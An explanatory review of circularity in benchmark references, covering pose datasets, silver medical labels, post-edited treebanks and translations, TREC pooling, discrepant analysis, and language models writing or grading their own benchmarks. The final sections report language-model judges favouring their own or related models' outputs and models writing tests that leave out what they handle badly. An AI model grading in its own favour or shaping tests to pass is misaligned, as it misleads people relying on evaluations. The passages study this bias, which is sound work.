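*Scene Coordinate Reconstruction*, a later paper by Brachmann, Wynn and colleagues, kept the scoring reference fixed and changed the training data. It trained ACE, a learned re-localiser in the same tradition as DSAC*, once on KinectFusion poses and once on COLMAP poses, and scored both versions against COLMAP poses on 7Scenes. The version trained on KinectFusion poses placed 71.5 percent of images within 5 cm and 5 degrees, and the version trained on COLMAP poses placed 97.6 percent. Like weather models trained on ERA5, the network learned the conventions and errors of its training reference, and it scored well only when the test reference shared them.

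The same experiment included ACE0, a version that starts without any poses and estimates them by minimising reprojection error, as COLMAP does. It scored 93.8 percent against the COLMAP poses, although it had never trained on them. The shared objective alone may have led both programs to similar errors, or both may have come close to the true poses.

The ACE0 researchers also judged poses by the images they produce, which avoids relying on either reference. They gave each method's poses to a program that learns a 3D scene from photographs, then compared its renderings of views it had not trained on with the real photographs. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when pixel errors are smaller. On 7Scenes, KinectFusion's poses averaged 18.7 decibels and COLMAP's averaged 21.2, which corresponds to a squared pixel error roughly 1.8 times as large for KinectFusion. KinectFusion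 scored higher than COLMAP's default settings only on the Stairs scene.

This is evidence that the SfM poses describe the colour images better, and it makes it seem less likely that circularity alone explains Active Search's high scores. But poses do well in a rendering test when they make the colour images agree with one another, which is close to what SfM optimises. The test is weaker evidence that the camera was actually at the estimated position.

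### What pose benchmarks do now

Brachmann and colleagues saw no complete solution in 2021, but they suggested four partial ones. A dataset could come with several references, which would favour methods that do well under all of them. The colour-only version of DSAC*, for example, ranked well under every reference but never first. Researchers could also group methods by their similarity to the reference algorithm and compare them only within a group, though this would not show which group is better. They could set error thresholds wide enough that the differences between references no longer matter, but on 12Scenes that would also hide most of the differences between methods. Finally, they could measure success at a practical task, such as robot navigation.

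Papers from 2025 and 2026 have adopted these ideas unevenly. *GSVisLoc* (2025) uses only the SfM poses for 7Scenes and describes them as more accurate, a stronger claim than the 2021 comparison supports. *Scene Coordinate Reconstruction Priors* (2025) reports results against SfM poses in the main paper and against depth-based poses in the appendix. Its method improves on the baselines under both, especially on Stairs, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of reference.

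*SAIL-Recon* (2025) scores poses against COLMAP's, notes that COLMAP's poses are only estimates, and adds a rendering test. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) also uses both kinds of score to compare SfM with neural networks that output all the poses in one pass. Even when SfM used only 256 features, its poses usually gave better renderings than the networks' poses. SfM's advantage here therefore does not come from being scored against its own output, although rendering has the bias toward colour images described above.

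Some widely used references contain mistakes. *ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two training images that look almost identical and have nearly the same position in the SfM reference, although they show different parts of a building. It warns that the same fault can affect test images, and that SfM alone has too little information to rule it out. It contrasts such references with LaMAR and Oxford Day & Night, two newer benchmarks that also use other sensors. Its own method still leads by 1 cm on Cambridge Landmarks, an outdoor benchmark with SfM poses (an average error of 10 cm against 11 cm for the runner-up). That lead means little unless the reference is known to be accurate to better than 1 cm.

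Other groups have returned to physical measurement. For *Princeton365* (2025), Kayan, Alexandropoulos and colleagues placed printed calibration boards in each scene and computed the reference poses from a camera view of the boards that is withheld from contestants. When they checked the method on nine recordings in a motion-capture room, its average error was 2.88 mm, compared with 11.4 mm for COLMAP. An error of about a centimetre matters little when the threshold is 5 cm, but at a 1 cm threshold the COLMAP reference would be about as inaccurate as the methods being evaluated.

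*Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale* (2025) pairs surveyed control points with a denser computed reference and estimates the uncertainty of the computed poses. The median uncertainty was 20 cm, so users know not to read much into smaller differences. *Place-Revisit Consistency Evaluation of Reference Poses* (2026) checks existing references against independent sensors. When a recording returns to the same place, laser scans and stereo images each give an estimate of how the camera moved between the two visits. If the two estimates agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong there.

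Measured references need checking too. Shi (2026), in *A Straight Line Is Not a Camera Pose*, found that the Bonn dataset records the orientation of the tracking markers instead of the camera's. The standard score for camera paths had not revealed this because it compares only positions, after aligning them.

### Expert labels and a sibling model's labels

In medical imaging, experts often label some of the reference images, and a model trained on those labels labels the rest. The two kinds are called *gold* and *silver* labels, respectively. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied the effect of this mixture in CSpineSeg, a public collection of 1,255 MRI scans of the neck. The task is to mark the vertebrae and the discs between them in each scan. About 40 percent of the scans have gold labels, which a researcher drafted and a radiologist revised. The dataset's own model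 produced the other labels, and no person reviewed them.

The usual score for this task is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlined areas divided by the sum of their sizes. If a model marks 100 points as disc, the reference also marks 100, and 90 of them coincide, the score is 0.9.

No scan in the collection has both expert (gold) and silver labels, so Juni and colleagues trained a model on 288 gold scans and used its output as silver labels for 76 expert-labelled test scans. The model under test had the same design and had trained on 318 gold and 480 silver scans. Its predictions scored 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the other model's labels.

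The sibling's labels only imitate the dataset's real silver labels, but another result suggests that they do so well. On the full test set of 228 scans, scored with whatever labels the dataset supplies, the model averaged 0.947. If the 76 gold scans averaged 0.897, the other 152 must have averaged about 0.972. Averaging over the whole test set therefore gives a score about 5 points higher than using only the scans with experts' labels.

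Juni and colleagues attribute the gain to the expert labels that both models trained on. The models also had the same design, which could by itself produce shared errors, and the study does not separate the two causes. Some of the gap of nearly 8 points may not be inflation, because two experts would not draw identical outlines, and this random variation lowers every model's score against the gold labels. The true accuracy may be somewhat above 0.897, and only a second expert labelling the same scans could show by how much.

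### How the reference changed a fairness verdict

Juni and colleagues were mainly interested in fairness, meaning whether the model worked equally well for patients of different sex, race and age. They ran 63 statistical tests on the 76 scans and corrected for the number of tests. None of the differences was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the sibling's labels, all of them involving age.

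The gap between the best and worst age groups' median Dice scores was 0.6 points out of 100 against the sibling's labels, down from 2.7 against the expert labels. But the scores within each group also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 5.8, and the corrected p-value for the three age groups fell from 0.27 to 0.026. Juni and colleagues call this drop in variation *variance collapse*. In their account, the expert labels contained enough noise to hide a slight age trend, and the sibling's labels removed the noise and made the trend look certain.

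The published numbers do not fully support this account. The gap shrank by a factor of about 4.5 and the spread by about 4, so the gap was no larger relative to the spread than before. The Kruskal–Wallis test depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking every difference equally would not change its result. The patients' order must have changed so that the age groups overlapped less, plausibly because quirks in individual expert labels shuffle the order at random and the sibling's labels don't contain those quirks.

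The change from 0 to 11 significant tests also exaggerates the effect of switching references. All 11 tests are variations on one comparison, and the age difference would already have had a p-value of about 0.03 against the expert labels without the correction. The model did worst on patients over 60 under both references, and these patients' spines show more degeneration. Juni and colleagues consider the gap too small to matter clinically. Using the sibling's labels therefore turned an existing but negligible difference into a formal finding of unequal performance.

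In earlier work on breast MRI, Parikh and colleagues found that silver labels biased against one group made the model's disadvantage for that group look larger than it was. The spine labels, which came from a close relative of the model under test, made the gap look smaller. Because the direction of the error depends on how the labels were made, Juni and colleagues ask for every label in a dataset to be marked as expert or machine-made. They also treat scores that are both much higher and much more uniform than those against expert labels as a sign that the reference is too close to the model.

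### An assistant trained on the labels that judge its users

A reference related to an AI assistant could also make the assistant look more useful to people than it is. Suppose the labels in a public collection of X-rays miss some cases of arthritis, and an assistant trained on them learns to miss those cases too. A person scored against the same labels then gets credit for accepting the assistant's wrong answer and loses a point for correctly disagreeing. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) looked for this effect.

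Baltay and colleagues asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once with an AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The assistant had been trained on labels from the same public repository as the X-rays, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right on only 70 percent of them. With the repository's labels as the reference, the students' accuracy was 60.4 percent without the assistant and 65.3 percent with it.

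They then had a radiologist and two radiology trainees grade the images without seeing the original labels. This panel graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent. The increase was not significant in the main analysis, although two secondary tests found a small benefit. Always answering "arthritis" would have scored 77.8 percent on those images.

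The breakdown by image complicates the conclusion that the better labels exposed a false benefit. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer with the assistant divided by the odds without it, so a value above 1 means the assistant helped.

| Images scored | Labels | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear images | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
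| The same 27 images | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 23 doubtful images | Repository | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| All 50, doubtful ones counted as healthy | Panel | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, doubtful ones counted as arthritic | Panel | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the repository's labels gave almost the same weak result as the panel's. The benefit shrank mainly because the analysis dropped the doubtful images, where the assistant had seemed most helpful. The last two rows test relabelling more fairly because they keep all 50 images, and the benefit is not significant in either row.

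Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the assistant and the repository shared a tendency to miss arthritis. The assistant agreed with the repository on 17 of the 28 images (61 percent) on which the panel disagreed with the repository, and on 18 of the other 22 (82 percent). Because the researchers' selection of images determined the assistant's errors, these results do not establish how such an assistant behaves in general.

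The results fit a milder form of circularity. When the panel could not settle on a grade for an image, the assistant steered students toward the repository's grade, which counted as an improvement because they were scored against the repository's labels. But the panel's grades are not a reliable standard either, because its members agreed little. Their Fleiss' kappa on the five-grade scale was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also graded arthritis more severely on average than the repository did. The study shows that the assistant's measured benefit depended on whose labels were used, but it can't show which labels were right.

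## What happens when people make the reference by correcting or pooling model outputs?

Raw program output, as in the pose benchmarks, is the cheapest kind of reference. Builders who can pay annotators often combine human work with model output through *post-editing* or *pooling*. In post-editing, annotators correct a model's draft, which is faster than starting from nothing. In pooling, people judge only the items that at least one contestant returned, and the benchmark counts everything else as wrong. Both methods use human judgement, but the models' outputs determine what people look at.

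### A reference copied from one of the contestants

The effect is easiest to see in a case with no model draft. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examines a commercial benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. It has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently marked nearly every prompt, and a third pass adjudicated about a third of them. The benchmark was released with one set of labels as its official reference. Separately, expert reviewers annotated about a tenth of the prompts from scratch.

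Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated the two annotators' labels as the outputs of two contestants. They scored both on the 2,628 prompts that the experts had also annotated, first against the official reference and then against the experts' labels. They used F1, which works like the Dice score but compares marked passages instead of image points. A passage matches only if its start, end and type all agree.

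| | Official reference | Experts' reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 |

A's lead came from an undocumented default. When the annotators disagreed and there was no third pass, the pipeline kept A's labels in 98.7 percent of cases. The official reference matched A's labels on 83.4 percent of the prompts and B's on 76.1 percent, whereas the experts' labels matched each model's labels on about 70.5 percent. Part of A's score therefore came from comparing A's labels with copies of themselves.

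The change in A's lead is statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.9 points. In Hindi, A went from 4.0 points ahead to 1.3 behind, but the 1.3 points could be chance, so the swap removed A's advantage without showing that B was better. B led in Polish under both references. In Swedish, where the experts' labels also happened to be closer to A's, A's score hardly changed.

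Kulshreshtha and colleagues also looked at the 135 prompts on which the official reference copied neither annotator. A's lead on those prompts was −0.09 points, about what we would expect if copying explained its advantage, but the interval runs from −4.5 to +4.5, so the check is inconclusive.

B's score was also inflated, by 2 points. Using the annotators' scores as a human baseline for a model would probably set that baseline too high, because the reference contains none of the model's answers. The study scored only human labels, so the size of the effect on comparisons between models is unknown.

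Here, having experts annotate a tenth of the prompts from scratch was enough to reveal the bias. The pipeline's records list the sample as random, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues could not confirm this. Another way to check for bias is to count how often the reference exactly matches each contributor's answer. This needs no new annotation, but it does require the original labels.

### Correcting a parser's draft

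Linguists adopted post-editing decades ago. In 1993 the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, reported that annotators agreed on 96.5 percent of word classes when they corrected a program's output, against 92.8 percent when they labeled from scratch. Correcting was also faster, and many later projects copied the method. But when two people correct the same draft, their labels also match wherever both miss a mistake.

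Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how much this favours the program that wrote the draft. They used two parsers, programs that work out which words in a sentence depend on which others, and how. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its object. They tested both parsers on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English.

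Five trained students worked on the sentences in randomly assigned roles. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, and a third and fourth corrected the output of the Turbo and RBG parsers, respectively. The correctors did not know where their drafts came from. This gave three references for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and its label right.

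| Reference | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers were nearly tied on the human reference, but each led by 3 to 4 points on the reference corrected from its own draft. Each also scored 2 to 3 points higher on the reference corrected from the *other* parser's draft than on the human one. Both parsers had trained on the same annotated sentences, so they probably shared some mistakes that correctors left in place. A post-edited reference can therefore favour related models as well as the drafting model itself.

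Turbo differed from the human reference on 17.7 percent of words. The student correcting its draft changed only 10.8 percent, so roughly two fifths of the apparent errors remained. Not all of them were real errors. The fifth student ranked the competing answers without knowing their origin. When a corrector had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the fifth student preferred the human reference 74 to 85 percent of the time. When both parsers gave the same answer, the fifth student preferred the human reference only 52 to 58 percent of the time. Many of these shared answers were probably acceptable alternatives, but they still raise the parsers' scores.

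Berzak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having annotators review only the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This should remove most errors specific to one parser, but the 2 to 3 points that both parsers gained would probably remain, because annotators would still see the parsers' shared answer first.

### Translations edited from an older system

Translation benchmarks have the same problem, and a text usually has more than one acceptable translation. *MMTE* (2024), a benchmark for translating metaphors, calls post-editing common practice. Its annotators compared and edited the outputs of four systems, and a panel of translators picked the best result. Using four drafts reduces any one system's influence, but systems outside the four may still be at a disadvantage.

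*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely post-edits follow the original draft. It used 24,220 English segments that an older system had translated into Hindi and people had then corrected, and compared each correction with the old draft and with a translation by GPT-OSS 120B, a newer language model. The correction was closer to the old draft in 55.3 percent of cases and closer to the new translation in 23.7 percent. Dhaipule and colleagues attribute this to editors keeping the old system's wording. Part of the gap could also arise if GPT-OSS 120B translates more freely, which would put its translations further from any reference, including an independent one.

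They also tested how such references affect a ranking, using 5,000 other segments. They fine-tuned the newer model in several ways and scored each version with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. Training the model to imitate the post-edits raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, but the share of translations that an AI judge passed on all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 points. Training it with their own method, StalePO, raised that share by 14.9 points, but BLEU fell to 36.4, the lowest of all. The two measures gave different results partly because the company's style guide calls for everyday words, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", where the old post-edits had formal ones.

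Professional translators confirmed the improvement on 2,000 segments, where the share passing every check rose by 13.8 percentage points. Scoring against the edited references therefore wrongly ranked the original model above the improved one. The evidence for the other versions is weaker because only the AI judge assessed them. The second-best version scored 41.0 BLEU, above the original model, so BLEU didn't reverse every comparison. StalePO's translations also became less accurate in some respects, so it may have deserved part of its lower score.

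### Judging only what the contestants found

To score a search engine fully, someone would have to judge which of perhaps half a million documents are relevant to each question, which is too many to read. TREC, a series of contests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, therefore uses pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that the participating systems ranked highest. The benchmark treats unread documents as irrelevant.

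Suppose system A returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and system B returns 2, 4 and 5. An assessor reads these five and finds that 1, 2 and 4 are relevant, so A and B each have two relevant results out of three. Later, system C returns 2, 6 and 7, all of which are relevant. Nobody has read 6 and 7, so they count as irrelevant, and C comes last with one out of three, although it is the best. A newcomer that resembled A and B and returned 1, 2 and 4 would score three out of three.

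Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, found that TREC measured the relative performance of systems reliably, although its pools probably missed many relevant documents. Zobel's test removes the relevant documents that only one system contributed and rescores that system. In the example, document 4 is B's only unique contribution, and without it B drops from two out of three to one. B would have received this lower score if it had been evaluated after the pool was built.

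Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, collected results from such tests. The average change in scores was 0.5 to 2.2 percent for four English-language collections, and 6.3 and 8.0 percent for two cross-language collections. Researchers regard the smaller changes as noise because switching assessors can change scores by as much.

One system's score in the 2005 contest fell 23 percent, from 0.266 to 0.202. The system had built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant to the same questions in an earlier collection. Buckley and colleagues showed that the pool favoured documents containing words from the question's title, because ordinary systems rank those documents first. As collections grow, such documents fill a fixed-size pool and leave less room for other relevant ones.

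Buckley and colleagues point out that the removal test is unreliable when all the contributing systems are similar. Removing one then changes little, because the others return the same documents. A benchmark pooled entirely from one model family could therefore pass the test.

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, built pools from half of the keyword-based systems or half of the neural systems in the 2019 contest, and used them to rank the remaining systems. They compared each ranking with the ranking from the full pool using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On a score based on the first ten results, pools from keyword systems gave a tau of 0.68 for documents and 0.61 for short passages. Pools from neural systems gave 0.85 and 0.88.

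This looks like family bias, but the keyword pools were also smaller, since there were only 11 keyword systems to split, compared with 26 or 27 neural ones. In most comparisons, the keyword pools ranked even the unused *keyword* systems worse than the neural pools did, which family bias cannot explain. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the number and variety of systems may account for part of the result.

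Larger and more varied pools can do much better. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) re-examined a 1999 collection. Its pools took the top 100 results from each of 71 entries, and the contest included entries produced by people searching interactively. They added five new entries, three of them neural, and had assessors read 3,842 unjudged documents from these and from old entries left out of the original pools. Only 158 were relevant, and the rankings before and after the new judgments correlated with a tau above 0.99. However, the best neural system ranked only about 50th of 134, so the study can't rule out that a much stronger system would find more unjudged relevant documents.

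Another safeguard is to judge any unjudged documents that each new system returns. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, using a language model as the judge, on four benchmarks and 11 systems. When they treated as irrelevant the documents that only one model family had found, 19 pairs of systems changed order. Judging those documents necessarily removed all 19 errors, because they defined the correct order as the one with every document judged.

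Adding the systems in 500 random orders never reversed the ranking of two systems whose final scores differed by more than 0.001. Reusing earlier judgments cut the number of judgments needed by about two thirds. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the contestants included an OpenAI model, so the relationship between judge and contestant could still affect the scores.

Reducing the number of judgments can also make a pool less fair. Some methods choose the next document to judge from whichever system has recently found the largest number of relevant documents. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) describes a question with 324 relevant documents where one system supplied a third of the relevant documents that such a method found. Voorhees concludes that builders should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents instead of the largest one.

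### Rechecking only the disagreements

Medicine has a related practice called *discrepant analysis*. Laboratories often compare a new test for an infection with an older one, such as growing the bacteria in a culture. The older test misses some infections, so a more sensitive new test looks wrong when it finds them. Researchers therefore recheck only the samples on which the two tests disagree, often with a third method that resembles the new one, and correct the reference accordingly.

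Let $a$ be the number of samples positive on both tests, $b$ those positive only on the new test, $c$ those positive only on the old one, and $d$ those negative on both. Sensitivity, the share of positives that the new test finds, is $a/(a+c)$. Specificity, the share of negatives that it reports as negative, is $d/(b+d)$. A recheck of the disagreements can move samples from $b$ to $a$ or from $c$ to $d$, and both moves help the new test. If the recheck agrees with the old test, the sample stays where it is. No sample can leave $a$ or $d$, so neither percentage can fall.

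Suppose 50 of 200 people are infected. The old test finds 40 of them and gives no false positives. The new test finds 45 and gives 6 false positives. Of the 5 infections it misses, the old test found 4. The tests disagree on 19 samples. The third row of the table assumes that a recheck repeats four of the new test's six false positives and misses two of the four infections that only the old test found.

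| Reference | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 36 | 15 | 4 | 145 | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Perfect recheck of the 19 | 45 | 6 | 4 | 145 | 91.8% | 96.0% |
| Recheck with a related method | 49 | 2 | 2 | 147 | 96.1% | 98.7% |
| Truth | 45 | 6 | 5 | 144 | 90.0% | 96.0% |

Even the perfect recheck makes sensitivity slightly too high, because nobody retests the infected person whom both tests missed. The related method inflates sensitivity much more, because it repeats some of the new test's mistakes. It still gives a specificity closer to the truth than the old test did, and defenders of discrepant analysis have argued that this is typical. Hadgu (2001) disputed that argument in *Discrepant analysis* and called the technique biased and unscientific.

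*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* is a published example. For a second bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, the new test and the reference method disagreed on three samples. After a recheck with another test that detects several organisms at once, the new test's sensitivity rose from 91 to 100 percent and its specificity from 96 to 100 percent. The published counts are inconsistent, since the new test's positives increase from 12 to 14, which a recheck with a different method could not cause.

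The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses this problem in its guidance on reporting such studies. The systematic review *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests* warns that the problem may have inflated the published accuracy of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea.

One remedy is to investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the original agreement figures and lists the rechecks separately. This prevents the one-sided gain that comes from correcting only disagreements, but the score still includes the old test's errors. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well, with a method unrelated to either test, would show how often both tests are wrong. Rechecking agreements would also help a benchmark whose builders recheck the answer key only where a leading model disagrees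 with it, because those rechecks can raise that model's score but never lower it.

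## Do language models do better on tests and grades from their own family?

In post-editing and pooling, people still make the final judgement. Builders of language model benchmarks often give that work to a language model, because expert-written tests are expensive and leading models soon score near the top of them. A model may write the questions or the reference answers, filter the questions, or grade the answers. Each job can raise or lower the scores of other models in the same family.

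### Writing the test and grading it

Some benchmark builders have the same model write the test and grade the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps the model in machine translation. They compared three of the best translation systems of 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish). All three models translated the texts into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written.

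The researchers turned the grades for each text into ranks, where 1 is the best, and averaged them. If $\theta_{ik}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the benchmark that model $k$ wrote and graded, and there are $n$ models, then model $i$'s self-bias is

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \theta_{ik}.$$

This is the model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other models' benchmarks. A negative value means the model ranks better on its own benchmark. The table gives the average ranks over the four languages.

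| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, so someone using one of these benchmarks to choose a translation system would have picked the model that made it. Claude came last on the other two benchmarks, so its self-bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55, compared with −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT-4.1.

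The formula uses the other models' rankings to estimate true quality, but those models favour themselves too. Suppose three models are equally good. Model A grades without bias and puts all three in joint first place, while B and C each put themselves first and the other two in joint second place. A's self-bias is 1 − 2 = −1, while B's and C's are 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unbiased model looks the most biased. The figures are therefore good evidence that the benchmarks tend to rank their own makers higher than other benchmarks do, but weak evidence of how biased each model is.

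Xu and colleagues also measured the self-bias from writing the texts and from grading the translations separately. To isolate the writing, they kept each model's texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a neural network that rates translation quality. Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but a constant preference for Gemini's translations would raise Gemini's rank on every test set and so largely cancel in the formula. The self-bias from writing alone was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. To isolate the grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts. For translation into English, this gave −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude.

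The researchers conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed a larger bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote. But GPT-4.1's bias was larger when it only graded (−0.44) than when it did both (−0.29), so the two effects do not simply add up, although the averages may not cover exactly the same languages.

They suggest that limited skill in a language causes much of the bias, because a model that writes Bemba poorly falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it then translates better than its competitors do. In support of this, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences, compared with 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's. Each model's texts also resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. All three models write varied text in English, and when they wrote in English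 and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction.

The researchers tested this explanation by comparing the 50 most repetitive of the 200 texts with the 50 most varied, using MetricX-QE to score the translations. The self-bias was −0.24 for Gemini, −0.30 for GPT-4.1 and −0.21 for Claude on the repetitive texts, and −0.17, −0.20 and +0.05 on the varied ones. Variety therefore reduced the bias from writing the texts. Repetition cannot explain the bias from grading, because Claude had the largest bias when it both wrote the texts and graded, though none of its texts was repetitive by the phrase count.

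A model can also make its test easier by leaving out what it translates badly. When the researchers asked a model to write a reference translation along with each text, its texts became easier for it to translate. In Bemba, Gemini's MetricX-QE score improved from 8.5 to 2.7 (lower is better).

An experiment with open-ended chat only partly supported this explanation. Gemini's and Claude's self-bias was within 0.07 of zero for prompts in English and Korean and, as predicted, larger for prompts in Bemba, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages. The bias mattered less when the contestants were far apart in quality. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 ranked three weaker open models, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, in the same order, so a benchmark of this kind may still separate systems of clearly different quality.

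### Writing the tasks but not grading them

Ordinary code can sometimes do the grading, which leaves only the effect of which model wrote the test. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require outside tools such as databases and web services. Models from several families wrote the tasks, and no family wrote more than 18 percent of the full collection. To write a task, a model pursued a goal with real tools, and a pipeline turned each successful run into a list of effects that any solution must produce. A program then checked whether a contestant produced those effects. A contestant had to succeed in all three attempts.

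The researchers compared each model's score on tasks from its own family with its score on the rest. Across the 17 models whose families had written tasks, the average difference was +0.5 points and the median −0.2, but some individual differences were very large.

| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
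| Kimi K2.6 | 48.2% | 39.3% | +8.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.1% | 52.0% | −7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

The negative differences at the bottom of the table are less certain than the positive ones at the top. Judging from the overall scores, MiniMax's family wrote about 25 of the 750 tasks and Claude's about 30, so a gap of 19 points is only about twice the sampling error. GLM's family wrote about 115, so its gap is more than five times the sampling error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

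The gap may still have nothing to do with family, because some families may write easier tasks. If GLM's tasks were easy for everyone, GLM-5.1 would do better on them without any family advantage. Five of the six Qwen models did worse on Qwen's tasks, as we would expect if those tasks were harder than average. Comparing GLM-5.1's lead over unrelated models on GLM's tasks with its lead on the other tasks would separate the two explanations.

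This problem also affects the researchers' correction. They recalculated each model's score without its own family's tasks, and GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3 to 46.4 percent and from second place to third. The rest of the ranking hardly changed. But each contestant was now scored on slightly different tasks, and only GLM-5.1's score left out GLM's tasks. If those tasks were easy, the correction put GLM-5.1 at an unfair disadvantage.

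The scoring method could produce a family advantage because it replays tool results from the original run, recorded when the task was made, instead of running the tools live. A call with no recorded result returns an error. The checks accept several routes to a solution, but a contestant that takes a valid route the original run never explored will fail. A model that tends to make the same calls as the task's writer will fail this way less often, just as a model in the weather case scores better if it repeats the habits of the system that produced the reference.

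### When a preference is justified

Many open-ended tasks have no list of effects for a program to check, so builders use a language model, usually called a judge, to grade the answers. Judges often rate their own answers higher than other models', which is not bias if the judge's answers are better.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 arithmetic questions. Both are right on 65, both are wrong on 5, only A is right on 25, and only B is right on 5. If A then judges which answer is better and makes no mistakes, it will choose its own answer in 25 of the 30 cases where only one is right. Its raw preference for itself is 83 percent, even though it is unbiased.

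To find out whether A is biased, we need gold answers to identify the 5 questions that only B got right. If A chooses its own wrong answer on any of them, it has made a grading error in its own favor. We can't detect bias from the other 25 questions, because an honest judge and one that always favors itself would make the same choices.

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and *family bias* means that it does the same for outputs from related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges' choices with the correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, and found that most of the apparent self-preference of strong judges was warranted because their answers were right. The paper also cites work by Roytburg and colleagues in which only about half of the previously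 reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter statistical test.

Gold answers can show that a judge wrongly chose its own answer, but not whether it did so because of the answer's style or because of a misconception. Rewriting both answers in a common style could reduce a preference for style, but would leave any factual error in place. Żatuchin reports that such rewriting reduced self-preference by a third to a half when Chen, Wang and colleagues tried it.

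### Comparing judges with human scores

For essays and advice there are no gold answers, but independent human scores can take their place. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine language models to 596 prompts, 5,364 answers in all. Three trained people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the score $\tilde S$ that judge $j$ gives to an answer:

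$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{family}] + \eta_d + \epsilon.$$

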